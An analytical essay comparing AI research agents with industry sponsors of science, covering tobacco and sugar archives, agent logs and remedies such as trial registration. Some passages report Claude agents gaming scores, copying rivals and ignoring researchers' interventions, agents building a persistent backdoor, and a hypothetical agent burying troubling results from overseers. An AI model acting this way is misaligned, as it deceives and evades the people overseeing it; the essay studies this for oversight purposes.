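Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, the AI recommended a random choice from the top tenth of researchers, which improved results only for separable problems. In the second, the AI used each researcher's whole strategy to recommend the single best change for her. This helped with both kinds of problem, and light use preserved diversity or even increased it slightly. The second remedy is very demanding because the AI needs complete information about a researcher's approach and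 must predict the effect of each change, but a version that sometimes made mistakes did only slightly worse.

Alignment research is probably closer to the entangled kind. A benchmark score is useful only once someone has judged what the benchmark reveals about a model, and that judgement affects which benchmark to use. The simulated researchers also know at once whether a change has helped, so bad advice sets them back only one round. Fazelpour and colleagues expect the harm in real research to be far greater. But all their simulated researchers work on the same problem, so the simulation can show a field converging on one method but not dropping a question.

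### Evidence that AI agents can be diverse

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found much less narrowing in an experiment with real agents. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each, with no memory of earlier runs and no human help. The agents studied whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data.

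The agents' analyses varied. Codex produced about 18 estimates per run and Claude Code about 53, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' results were broadly in line with the human teams' results. The researchers recorded 174 choices for each statistical model, and no model by either agent matched any of the sampled human teams' models on all of them.

The details are less reassuring. Alizadeh and colleagues measured how similar two analyses were by dividing the number of choices they shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was 0.70 for pairs of Codex analyses and about 0.45 for both human pairs and Claude Code pairs. Although different companies built them, Claude Code and Codex also resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the human teams (0.38 and 0.45).

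Both agents also chose a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. Even if each run were sound, a reader of all 40 would learn little about how immigration affects opinion in Poland or Hungary.

This is good evidence that copies of one model won't all do the same thing. But Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents their question, so the diversity they found was in methods. The same agents might still agree on which questions to ask if they chose their own.

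### Cheap research and neglected questions

AI also weakens one of the main reasons fields neglect questions, which is that only the main funder can afford to study them. Bibby complained of this problem in research on decay-causing foods. When a research agent costs a few dollars an hour, a small university or charity can pay to study a question that a large funder left off its agenda.

Access to AI models is already spreading. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions an initiative to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. No industry sponsor gave that many people the use of its laboratory and left them free to work against its interests.

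Cheaper research would also make omissions more informative. A laboratory that can afford ten studies has to leave out most questions, so any one omission is weak evidence of anything. If it can afford a thousand and still never studies whether its model behaves differently when unobserved, lack of money no longer convincingly explains the omission.

However, the argument is limited because some alignment experiments need access to a developer's unreleased models or a great deal of computing power, which remain scarce, and because extra capacity doesn't necessarily go to neglected questions. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned in September that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. If alignment researchers did the same, outsiders would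 find it harder to see which questions nobody was studying.

Cheap research lets scientists study known questions that they couldn't afford to before, but someone still has to think of the questions that nobody has raised. If most of the 100,000 scientists ask the same model for ideas, they may get similar lists that omit the same questions.

### What people have time to read

Even if agents do study everything, people still have to read the results, and they have no more time to do so than before. In one future that Anthropic has described, according to The Next Web, humans still set the research direction, but a company of 100 people could do the work of an organisation of 100,000. Each person would then answer for the work of 1,000. If she spent a 40-hour week only reading, she would have 2.4 minutes for each person's weekly work.

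No single model family chooses for much of the field yet, but output is already growing faster than the time available to check it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. Unless the company's review time has also doubled, each result gets less review. Chan and colleagues propose measuring how researchers spend their time and whether oversight keeps up with automated research.

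Checking can be slow even in mathematics, where experts largely agree on what counts as a proof. Scientific American reports that after OpenAI announced a set of results by its Astra model, experts spent days going through a nearly 250-page paper. They found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. OpenAI had initially said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The readers who caught this knew the literature well, as few people do for any given problem.

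Readers also have to check papers they could once have skimmed, because some quick signs of quality have become less reliable. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of 2.1 million preprints which found that complex writing used to go with higher-quality work, but that the relationship reversed among authors who used language models. They also cite an audit of medical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023.

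Agents can take over some of this checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. This helps reliability, although a copy of the model that wrote a paper may well miss the same mistakes. Rerunning studies also doesn't show which ones deserve a person's time.

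Somebody or something has to make that choice, and software at Anthropic already makes a similar one about possible safety problems, though not about research findings. Mint reports that the company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human. Software alone judges about 2,000 cases for every one that a person sees.

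An agent with the same role in research could hide troubling results without omitting any studies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents complete 1,000 studies, 30 of which contain a troubling result, and that people have time to read 20. If people pick the 20 at random, they have about a 46% chance of seeing at least one troubling result. If an agent picks, and is a tenth as likely to choose a troubling study as any other, the chance is about 6%. If the agent instead put troubling studies first, all 20 would contain a troubling result. All 1,000 studies would be available in each case, so someone checking for missing questions would find nothing wrong.

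Sponsors did something similar when they promoted the trials they liked, such as the Risperdal trial that appeared in six journals. But doctors could also consult journals and colleagues that the company didn't control. A supervisor who relies on one model family to do the research, rank the results and summarise them has fewer independent sources.

An agent also has influence through the summary it writes. In another part of their experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 out of 20 to 18. For Codex it rose only from 3 to 5. The researchers had asked for this bias, so the result doesn't show that agents would slant their conclusions unprompted. It does show that an agent's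 conclusions can be clearly slanted even when its estimates barely change, which is a problem for supervisors who only have time to read the conclusions.

The same choice arises when a laboratory assembles its safety assessment. An assessment based on a few key papers is easier to check for shared assumptions than one based on thousands. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an agent selects the key papers, the laboratory is relying on the agent's judgement about which ones matter. They propose research into an alternative, in which an agent condenses a large body of work into a few new studies. A second agent then tries to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and the first is scored on how accurate the predictions are. This would discourage the first agent from dropping an inconvenient result, but only if the original work included that result.

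## What AI logs show that company archives did not

A supervisor who distrusts an agent's summary can open the log and read what the agent did. Outsiders had no such record when tobacco and sugar companies were choosing what research to fund, and they learned the companies' reasons from internal papers, mostly decades later. If people can see an AI agent's choices in its logs while they can still correct them, the agent is less like an industry sponsor.

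### How the tobacco papers came out

Smokers and their families began suing American tobacco companies in 1954, and the companies kept winning for decades. Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, attributes much of this success to keeping internal papers hidden. She represented Minnesota and a health insurer in their case against the industry, so her account is partisan, but it quotes the papers at length. By her count, the companies produced almost no internal documents in court before the 1980s, and about 1.7 million pages during that decade.

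In 1994 a whistleblower leaked a few thousand pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. One set went to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who later co-wrote the studies of the sugar industry's papers. He gave it to the UCSF Library. The company sued to have it removed and lost. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used leaked papers to examine how involved the industry's lawyers were in choosing research projects.

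Minnesota filed its suit in the same year as the leak and obtained about 35 million pages in four years. The companies objected to nearly every request, and the disputes led to more than a dozen appeals, two of them to the US Supreme Court. Walburn and her colleagues read the papers one page at a time, including thousands of pages about tobacco beetles, and copied only 1–2% of them. Near the end of the trial, they received about 40,000 more documents that the companies had withheld as confidential legal communications. The courts had found that many of these contained science rather than legal advice, and that the companies could not use confidentiality to conceal a crime or fraud.

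The 1998 settlement of that case opened the papers to the public, and a national settlement later that year required the companies to put their documents online. *Open doorway to truth*, a retrospective on the Minnesota trial, estimates that the two agreements released about 70 million pages.

### How the sugar papers came out

Cristin Kearns found the sugar industry's letters without a lawsuit, through a 2010 Google search for "International Sugar Research Foundation" and "archives". The letters were in the University of Illinois's files of Roger Adams, a chemistry professor who advised the foundation and its predecessor from 1959 until he died in 1971. According to Kearns and colleagues, 1,551 pages of the files concerned the industry, or about one page for every 45,000 in the tobacco collections.

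### What the papers proved

Comparing published studies can establish a funding effect, but it can't show how that effect came about. Bero makes this point in the National Academies proceedings and adds that the tobacco industry's plans to influence scientific standards became public only through litigation. Internal company documents can show what people knew, what they decided, and which studies they stopped.

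In 1958, three British scientists visited nearly every American tobacco company and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Their report stayed in company files for almost forty years while the industry told courts that nobody had proved the link. Even specialists were surprised by how much the companies had known. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Papers Surprised Him, Expert Says* quotes Richard Hurt, who ran the Mayo Clinic's centre for nicotine dependence and was the first witness in the Minnesota trial, as saying he "had not even dreamed there had been this much work done".

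The papers also recorded who chose the research, which readers could not have learned from the published studies. Notes from 1978, apparently of a meeting of tobacco industry officials, record a complaint that the industry had "abdicated" the direction of its science to lawyers. The same year, a senior official at the industry's research council suggested renaming it the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research".

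A study that a sponsor stops may leave no trace in the literature. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructed one such case, Project 259. From 1968 the sugar foundation paid W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham to study how gut bacteria affect the way rats process sugar and starch. An early experiment suggested that a sugary diet might raise the activity of an enzyme that other scientists had linked to bladder cancer. A later one suggested that gut bacteria help sugar raise blood levels of certain fats.

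Pover needed another 12 weeks to finish the project. In September 1970, after 27 months of support, the foundation's head of research rated the project's value to the industry as "nil", and the foundation gave Pover no more money. Kearns and colleagues could find no published results.

### What the papers left open

The records of Project 259 show that the foundation knew the preliminary results and let the money run out, but not why it did so. Kearns and colleagues think it plausible that the foundation expected the lapse in funding to prevent damaging results from appearing, but they also say it is unclear why Pover never published. He may have failed to find another funder in time, or he may have finished the work and found no journal that would take the results. The equipment had also arrived late, so even a funder with no stake in the results might have lost patience.

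A better-known case caused an open dispute. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) examined the foundation's secret funding of a 1967 review in which Harvard scientists discounted evidence linking sugar to heart disease. The paper relied mainly on 31 pages of letters, according to KQED's *Sugar Industry Funded 1960s Harvard Research That Blamed Heart Disease on Fat*.

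The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer examined the archival evidence and found no "smoking gun". According to a summary of their argument by Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*, the Harvard group had already concluded that saturated fat was the greater danger, in a study that the dairy industry had paid for and did not welcome. The sugar industry then funded scientists who already agreed with it. Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that the historians had criticised news stories, press releases and a podcast instead of the peer-reviewed papers.

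Both sides accept that the industry paid for the review. If the historians are right, it was a case of industrial selection. Letters between a funder and a scientist can't do much to settle which of the two accounts is correct, because they would probably look similar under both.

### Two kinds of record

A research agent's log differs from a company archive in several ways.

| | Company archive | Agent's log |
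|---|---|---|
| When people or software make it | When somebody chooses to write something down, often after the decision | Automatically, from the first step |
| Who holds it | The company and its lawyers, and sometimes an outside correspondent | Usually the developer |
| What it covers | Letters, memos, minutes and reports, with gaps wherever people talked or destroyed paper | Messages, tool calls and written reasoning, but not the computation inside the model |
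| When outsiders see it | After a lawsuit, a leak or a lucky search, often decades later | Whenever the holder allows, possibly within minutes and possibly never |

The greatest advantage of an AI log is that it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to write. Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, left a note about sending documents to the company's laboratory in Cologne and keeping them there. Important letters were to go to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy". In 1969, R.J. Reynolds' research director promised to remove research reports from the company's files if its legal defence required it. Associated Press' *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted* notes that nothing presented in court on the day it covers suggested the company had done so.

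If its developer has set up the logging properly, an agent can't easily keep a decision off the record by making a telephone call. But the developer can delete the log or never release it. The developer could also route sensitive research through its lawyers and claim confidentiality, as Brown & Williamson planned to do.

An agent's log may also have no way of reaching the public by chance. Kearns could find the sugar papers because the foundation had mailed letters to a professor who kept them. When a developer runs agents on its own computers, no outside correspondent has a copy. An outside laboratory that rents the model will have the messages and tool calls, but may receive only a summary of the reasoning. Such a summary can make the reasoning seem more or less candid than it was. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's summaries were more candid than its full reasoning.

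The size of a record is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed at least a billion decisions in August 2026, roughly 30 for every page that Minnesota obtained in four years. Nobody could read that many one at a time. Software can search them all, but it may not find the right things.

### Inside automated alignment runs

Arcadia Impact, which has an alignment team, published three case studies in 2026 that show what can be learned from logs. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents receive a task and a description of how their work will be scored. Each agent submits findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and a program scores them on a test that the agents can't see. The scores go on a leaderboard, and the agents can read one another's submissions. A run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions.

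The team's most useful tool for judging a run is the "check-in". Partway through a run, the researchers copy the agent's conversation so far and ask the copy what it is working on and why. The original agent continues without seeing the questions. A second model then rates the answer and the agent's behaviour from 0 (pursuing only the score) to 100 (pursuing what the researcher wanted). The team can also do this after a run has ended, from any point in the log.

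A historian can't do this with an archive. When Minnesota's lawyers asked Osdene about his note, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself, and nobody could go back and question him on the day he wrote it.

#### A run that looked good

In the first case, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as the colour red, a dog and a triangle, so that it could supply the rest of a bundle when given part of it. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work.

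The check-ins showed that some agents had at times focused on raising their scores. One dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and others spent parts of the run trying to score higher without improving their methods. The copies described this quite openly when asked. Arcadia Impact says the lapses were too small to spoil the run, which seems fair given the steady progress. But the researcher had missed them, and the final results alone would not have revealed them.

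#### A run with a broken score

For the second task, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that later training would not remove. Researchers study such models to test whether safety methods work on behaviour that is hard to remove. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, so they had nothing more to gain on the leaderboard.

The agents responded by inventing their own harder tests, used these to improve their methods, and eventually found a way to make the backdoor survive. Arcadia Impact considers this by far its most successful run. It suggests that the agents were free to work on the purpose of the task because they could no longer chase its score. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, the agents again noticed the problem and built stronger tests.

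This is encouraging evidence about how agents choose questions. An agent optimizing only for its score would have had no reason to make the test harder, so a preference for easy measurement can't fully explain the agents' choices. But the evidence comes from only two runs of one task, and people had chosen the topic. The agents also made the new tests themselves, and a flaw in those tests would have affected all the work that followed.

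The work was hard to check because the agents' descriptions became harder to follow the longer they worked, as in the team's other runs. In one representative title from late in the run, the agents wrote that a result "completes the keying x meta 2x2". A supervisor could have the complete log and still not know what the agents were doing. The agents weren't necessarily hiding anything, since human teams also develop private shorthand.

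#### A run that looked bad

The third task was to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety had spread to the researchers who use it. Arcadia Impact assigned this thesis, and the runs provide no good evidence for it. Another language model scored the posts, and its scores varied by chance. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because all the agents had turned to exploiting that variation. The researchers intervened to ask for proper research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

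A second attempt with a different Claude model and no interventions went much the same way, and the researcher dismissed it. This time the check-ins showed some real work. One agent had restarted with no memory of the contest and begun collecting data from an online forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

Arcadia Impact cautions that asking for only one side of an argument may have encouraged the agents to behave badly. In both attempts, the agents also chose the same main evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a popular testing program, though the team hadn't suggested it. An agenda drawn up by several Claude models might therefore be less varied than one would expect from the number of models.

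These are illustrative cases from one team, and they concern how agents carried out assigned tasks. The logs revealed poor work in a run the researcher had praised and good work in one the researcher had dismissed.

### When the reasoning is wrong

Arcadia Impact acknowledges that a model could lie in a check-in. The questions can also be leading, such as whether the agent would behave differently without competition. A log contains both the agent's answers and the work it submitted, and the work is usually better evidence.

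The reasoning an agent writes while it works has a similar weakness. In Betley and colleagues' betting task, an auditor who searched the Claude models' reasoning for an admission of bias would mostly have found denials. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that monitors can learn less from its reasoning.

The tobacco papers were strong evidence partly because their writers did not expect outsiders to read them. In 1969 William Dunn of Philip Morris advised colleagues against describing cigarette smoke as a drug, but added, "It is, of course". He worried about what would happen if the idea went "beyond these walls". People who expect a hostile reader write less down, as Osdene's instructions show. A model may have learned from its training data that developers routinely monitor their agents' reasoning, so its logs can be less frank than a company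 archive even if they are far more complete.

### Questions that leave no entry

An agent's log can include its reason for rejecting a question only if the agent considered that question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field needs answers to 50 questions. The log shows that the agent considered 40, chose 12 and gave a reason for rejecting each of the other 28. An auditor can compare those 28 reasons with the reasons for the 12 choices and look for a pattern. The remaining ten questions are not in the log, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the agent never thought of them or something in its training steered it away before it wrote anything.

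The auditor also can't tell from the log that there are ten of them. That takes the list of 50, which has to come from another source.

Company archives had the same gap, but sponsors with a clear commercial motive tended to discuss the questions that threatened them. In its 1950 report, for example, the sugar foundation named the remedy it hoped to avoid. A human organisation also has to coordinate many people to keep avoiding a subject, and that coordination produces documents. Thousands of copies of a model can avoid a subject without coordinating if the tendency is built into the model.

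### Finding what one looks for

Arcadia Impact suspects that researchers who already have an opinion of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. Even if the AI searches accurately, their opinion may not change. For example, a researcher who believes a run went well might ask for its best results and never ask about copying.

Selection also affected the tobacco papers. Minnesota's lawyers copied 1–2% of the collection to use as exhibits against the companies, and every other state that sued used the same set. These were probably the most revealing pages, but lawyers preparing a case have little reason to copy a memo in which a company behaves well. Later researchers could check the selection because the rest of the collection was open to them. The UCSF Library's *Industry Documents Library* (2002) now holds 14 million tobacco industry documents.

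With enough records, someone can find support for almost any suspicion. Suppose that one in every 100,000 of an agent's innocent decisions happens to look like an attempt to avoid a threatening question. Both this rate and the innocence are assumptions for the sake of illustration. A billion decisions would then contain

$$10^9 \times 10^{-5} = 10{,}000$$

suspicious examples, enough to fill a long and alarming report about an agent with no bias at all. An auditor would need to know how often similar wording appears when the agent drops harmless questions.

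### How far the logs weaken the analogy

For someone with full access, logs make the comparison with a sponsor much weaker. Arcadia Impact could see what its agents were doing within hours, while the story of Project 259 took 47 years to come out. Its team could also test an explanation by questioning a copy of an agent and rerunning the whole task, which Kearns and her critics could not do. An agent that drops a threatening question for a poor reason is much easier to catch than a foundation that did so in a private meeting.

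Outsiders gain much less from the logs. The most damaging tobacco papers had existed since the 1950s, but the public did not benefit from them until a court, a whistleblower or a settlement forced their disclosure. Outsiders who want to see an agent's log today depend mainly on the developer's consent. Even METR, which Anthropic had invited in, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

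Logs protect better against research bias that serves the agent than against bias that serves its developer. A company that fears its agents are avoiding research into their own hidden goals has the logs and a reason to study them. If the agents are instead neglecting faults in the company's products, the company still holds the logs, but it benefits from the neglect, as Philip Morris did.

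## Which remedies for sponsored science changed the questions asked

Most remedies for sponsored science don't require access to a company's private papers. Journals ask authors to declare who paid for a study, regulators ask researchers to register trials in advance, and governments and charities pay for work that companies avoid. A remedy can reduce agenda bias only if it affects which studies begin.

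| Remedy | Stage | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding of neglected comparisons | Question | A government pays for a study that no company has reason to run |
| Pooled funds | Question | Companies pay into a fund, and other people choose the projects |
| Priority-setting by patients and clinicians | Question | They publish a ranked list of unanswered questions for funders |
| Refusal of a sponsor's money | Question and conduct | An institution turns down the money and the influence that comes with it |
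| Trial registration | Conduct and reporting | Researchers name a trial's main outcome before they have results |
| Disclosure of funding | Reporting | Authors tell readers who paid |
| Weighing evidence by funder | Use of results | Reviewers consider who paid and look for missing questions |

Four of these seven types of remedy act at least partly on the choice of research question. But those remedies mostly depend on particular institutions, while journals and regulators have adopted disclosure and registration very widely.

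### Disclosure of funding

Disclosure can work only if authors declare their ties and readers then change how much they trust the study. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025), published in *Research Integrity and Peer Review*, reviews the evidence on both steps in drug and medical device research.

Across the surveys in the review, a median of 97% of biomedical journals had disclosure rules for authors. But across studies of journal articles, a median of only 33.4% of articles included the required statement, and these studies did not check whether the statements were true. Other researchers compared authors' statements with records such as the payments that companies must report. The share of statements that matched completely ranged from 1% in a study of ophthalmology journals to 94% at some surgery conferences, and the highest rates came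 from groups in which most authors had no ties to declare.

Readers don't seem to react much to disclosed conflicts of interest either. American obstetricians and gynaecologists said in a survey clinicians should discount a claim when the researcher has a conflict, but a randomised experiment with doctors from the same population found no such discount. A trial with French general practitioners also found no evidence that disclosure affected their confidence in a study's conclusions. Peer reviewers at an emergency medicine journal gave manuscripts similar ratings whether or not the authors had declared a conflict.

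Statements about a sponsor's role can also be unreliable. Bero and her colleagues asked the lead academic investigators of 200 industry-funded drug trials about papers stating that the sponsor had no role in the trial's design or conduct. According to the National Academies proceedings, 92% said the sponsor had been involved in the design and 73% in the data analysis. Redman (2023) points out in *Rebalancing commercial and public interests in prioritizing biomedical, social and environmental aspects* that even an accurate statement has limited value, because it shows that a link exists but not how much it affected the research.

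None of this evidence concerns the choice of questions. Disclosure could in principle embarrass a company into funding different topics, but the experiments tested only how people judge finished work. Bero thinks disclosure doesn't remove bias but does let researchers study it. That is useful because nobody can compare the topics that different funders choose without knowing who funded what.

### Trial registration

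A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials. Researchers who register a trial have to name its main outcome in advance, which makes it much harder to measure ten things and then present the most successful one as the trial's purpose.

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). They examined 55 large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, between 1970 and 2012. Each trial tested a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease and cost more than $500,000 a year.

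| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. Unpublished failures probably do not explain the difference, because the NHLBI publishes nearly all of its large trials and because hiding failures would have raised the success rate.

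None of the earlier trials were registered in advance and all of the later ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less room to help. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside scientists had initiated most of the earlier ones.

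The trials also began to measure different outcomes. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, the main outcome was a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or artery width, in 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones. This changed the question, but it explains little of the fall in trials finding a benefit. Among trials that measured events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. If each kind of trial had kept its earlier success rate, about 13 of the 25 later trials would have found a benefit, instead of two.

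Registration probably explains some of the remaining difference, given how many trials succeeded on a secondary measure. But it had no visible effect on the choice of comparator. Before 2000, 60% of the trials used a placebo, and afterwards 64% did. Only three of the earlier trials and two of the later ones tested a treatment against an active alternative. A company can register a trial against a placebo as easily as one against a competitor's drug.

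A rule also needs enforcement, and Redman reports that American agencies have not enforced the legal duty to report results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Publishing a study plan doesn't guarantee that the plan is good. Petticrew, Glover and colleagues (2023), in *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, mention that British American Tobacco published a study protocol in a predatory journal, one that will print almost anything and had a dog on its editorial board.

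### Public money for neglected questions

Only two of Kaplan and Irvin's 55 trials found significant harm on their main outcome. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that the heart-rhythm drugs were dangerous, and part of the Women's Health Initiative showed that oestrogen with progestin increased heart disease. Public money paid for both trials, from which companies had little to gain because they already sold the treatments. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that estimated the hormone trial returned about $140 for every dollar spent.

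Individual trials can't show whether public funders generally choose different questions. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) compared the treatments in registered trials from 2003 to 2012 with those that patients and clinicians wanted studied. Drugs made up 86% of the treatments in commercial trials and 37% in non-commercial trials, but only 18% in the patients' and clinicians' priorities. By this measure, non-commercial trials were almost three-quarters of the way from commercial trials to the patients' and clinicians' priorities.

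The gap may be less of a fault than it seems. The priorities were questions that research had not yet answered, so if companies had already tested the drugs thoroughly, patients and clinicians would ask more about exercise, talking therapies and other treatments. The comparison also rests on only 126 treatments named in the priorities, according to a correction by Crowe and colleagues. Still, it is fairly direct evidence that the mix of questions varies with the source of funding.

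Public funding doesn't automatically reach every neglected question. Very few of the NHLBI trials tested one drug against another, the comparison that companies have most reason to avoid. Redman argues that American policy has also built commercial priorities into publicly funded research, for example by using public money for the early development of products. The specialists who advise public funders also have an interest in directing money to their own fields.

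### Pooled funds

A pooled fund is meant to use companies' money without letting the companies pick the projects. The best-known example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies how vehicle emissions and other air pollution affect health. By its own account, the institute grew out of a 1977 legal requirement that car companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and their regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), didn't trust each other, and each side's research mostly served to defend its position.

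The EPA and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to do research for both of them, and they split its core funding equally. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board. The board then appoints a research committee without asking the sponsors, and that committee chooses all the projects by competition. A carmaker can therefore object to a board member, but it has no vote on whether the institute studies diesel fumes.

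The institute studies a question that threatens the car industry, since evidence of harm can lead to stricter limits on cars. But the law had already required the industry to study that question, so the institute may have changed the general topic less than it changed who chose the projects and how much people trusted the results.

Evidence of the Health Effects Institute's wider effect comes mostly from interested parties. The institute's fact sheet, *Energy Research Program* (2025), credits its research with a "prominent and critical role" in informing American air quality standards. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) praises the institute's impartiality, but the agency is one of its two main sponsors and had given it $25 million for 2015–2020. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), an early outside review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined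 the quality of the institute's research and whether it had reduced disputes, but only 4 of 49 projects were complete then. Comparing the institute's projects over several decades with those that the EPA and the carmakers chose when they acted alone would provide better evidence.

Pooling sponsors' money isn't enough by itself to change the questions asked. Five tobacco companies shared the cost of the Center for Indoor Air Research, and its peer-reviewed projects avoided second-hand smoke. Unlike the Center, the Health Effects Institute has public money and a committee that its sponsors don't appoint. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences matters more, and the industries and laws also differed.

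Sponsors of a voluntary fund can also stop paying. The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan* (2025) gives high priority to flexible planning and budgets, partly so that the institute can respond to unexpected needs, and adds that its sponsors value this flexibility. Flexibility is useful in research, but an institute that depends on renewed sponsorship has a reason to avoid surprising its sponsors too often.

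A compulsory levy would take away that power. Italy taxes drug companies to pay for research in the public interest, and *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* suggests this as a possible model for other countries. The reviewers report no evidence that the tax changed which questions Italian researchers studied, and they call for research on whether such measures work.

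### Letting patients and clinicians set priorities

The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation founded in 2003, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on what researchers should study. Each of its partnerships covers one condition or area of care. A partnership collects questions through a survey, sorts them into a list of 40 to 70, and checks that research hasn't already answered them. A second survey reduces the list to 20 or 30, and the participants then agree on a top ten at a workshop. Organisations with a commercial interest in the topic can't fund the process.

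The James Lind Alliance's partnerships produce lists of questions that no sponsor chose, but the alliance has no budget to fund the research. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships. Funders said the lists were only one influence among many, and the lists seemed to have most influence when a priority already suited a funder's remit, culture and values. Partnerships did better when their members had committed to follow-up work, such as turning a broad priority into a question a study could answer.

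The partnership on Lyme disease went badly. Doctors disagree about the chronic form of the disease, and the patient organisation couldn't persuade any clinical researchers to join the steering group. Seven years later, no British research had addressed any of the priorities.

Tatum's dissertation, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, followed 525 questions from top-ten lists and found that 17% had led to funded research, an average of fewer than two per list. Some kind of follow-up occurred for 45%, a figure that includes the funded research and earlier steps such as a brief for a funder.

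Nobody knows how many of these questions would have been funded without the list, so it is hard to say whether 17% is a good result. Questions nearer the top of a list were more likely to lead to funded research. This suggests that the ranking had some influence, although patients and funders may just agree on what is most important. Questions also did better if they specified the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, or if they asked about evaluating a treatment. Those questions most resemble the ones in an ordinary clinical trial. A patient's vaguer question may be just as important, but someone has to rewrite it before a funder will consider it.

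A research network for children's emergency medicine has had much more success. It published its first list of priorities for Britain and Ireland in 2015, and *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that studies across several hospitals have since addressed most of them. Some of these studies changed national guidelines. This is the best evidence here that a published list can become a field's actual agenda.

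The network had a large advantage because its own members wrote the list and then ran many of the studies. They may have listed questions they already planned to study, in which case the list didn't change their agenda. No patients or families took part in 2015, and the paper acknowledges that the professionals may have had their own research agendas. The Lyme partnership included patients but no researchers, and its questions went unanswered.

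### Refusing the money

An institution can also refuse a sponsor. *Conrad and Becker’s “10 Criteria” Fall Short of Addressing Conflicts of Interest* quotes a 2008 rule from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, which bars research funding from parties whose activities conflict with its mission. The rule names the tobacco industry as an example.

An institution that refuses a company's money protects its own agenda, because the company can't influence it by threatening to withdraw funding. But the company can still pay another laboratory to study the topic it prefers. Refusal also doesn't fund the neglected question, which may remain unstudied unless another funder supports it. No study cited here measured whether a refusal changed what a field studied.

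Refusing company support could also be expensive in fields that depend on industry. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's study. Only two of the 25 found a benefit, so company support didn't guarantee a favorable result in trials that a public agency helped to run. Public control and advance registration may give the conduct of a study much of the protection that refusal would. They give less protection if company support determines which trials researchers can afford to run.

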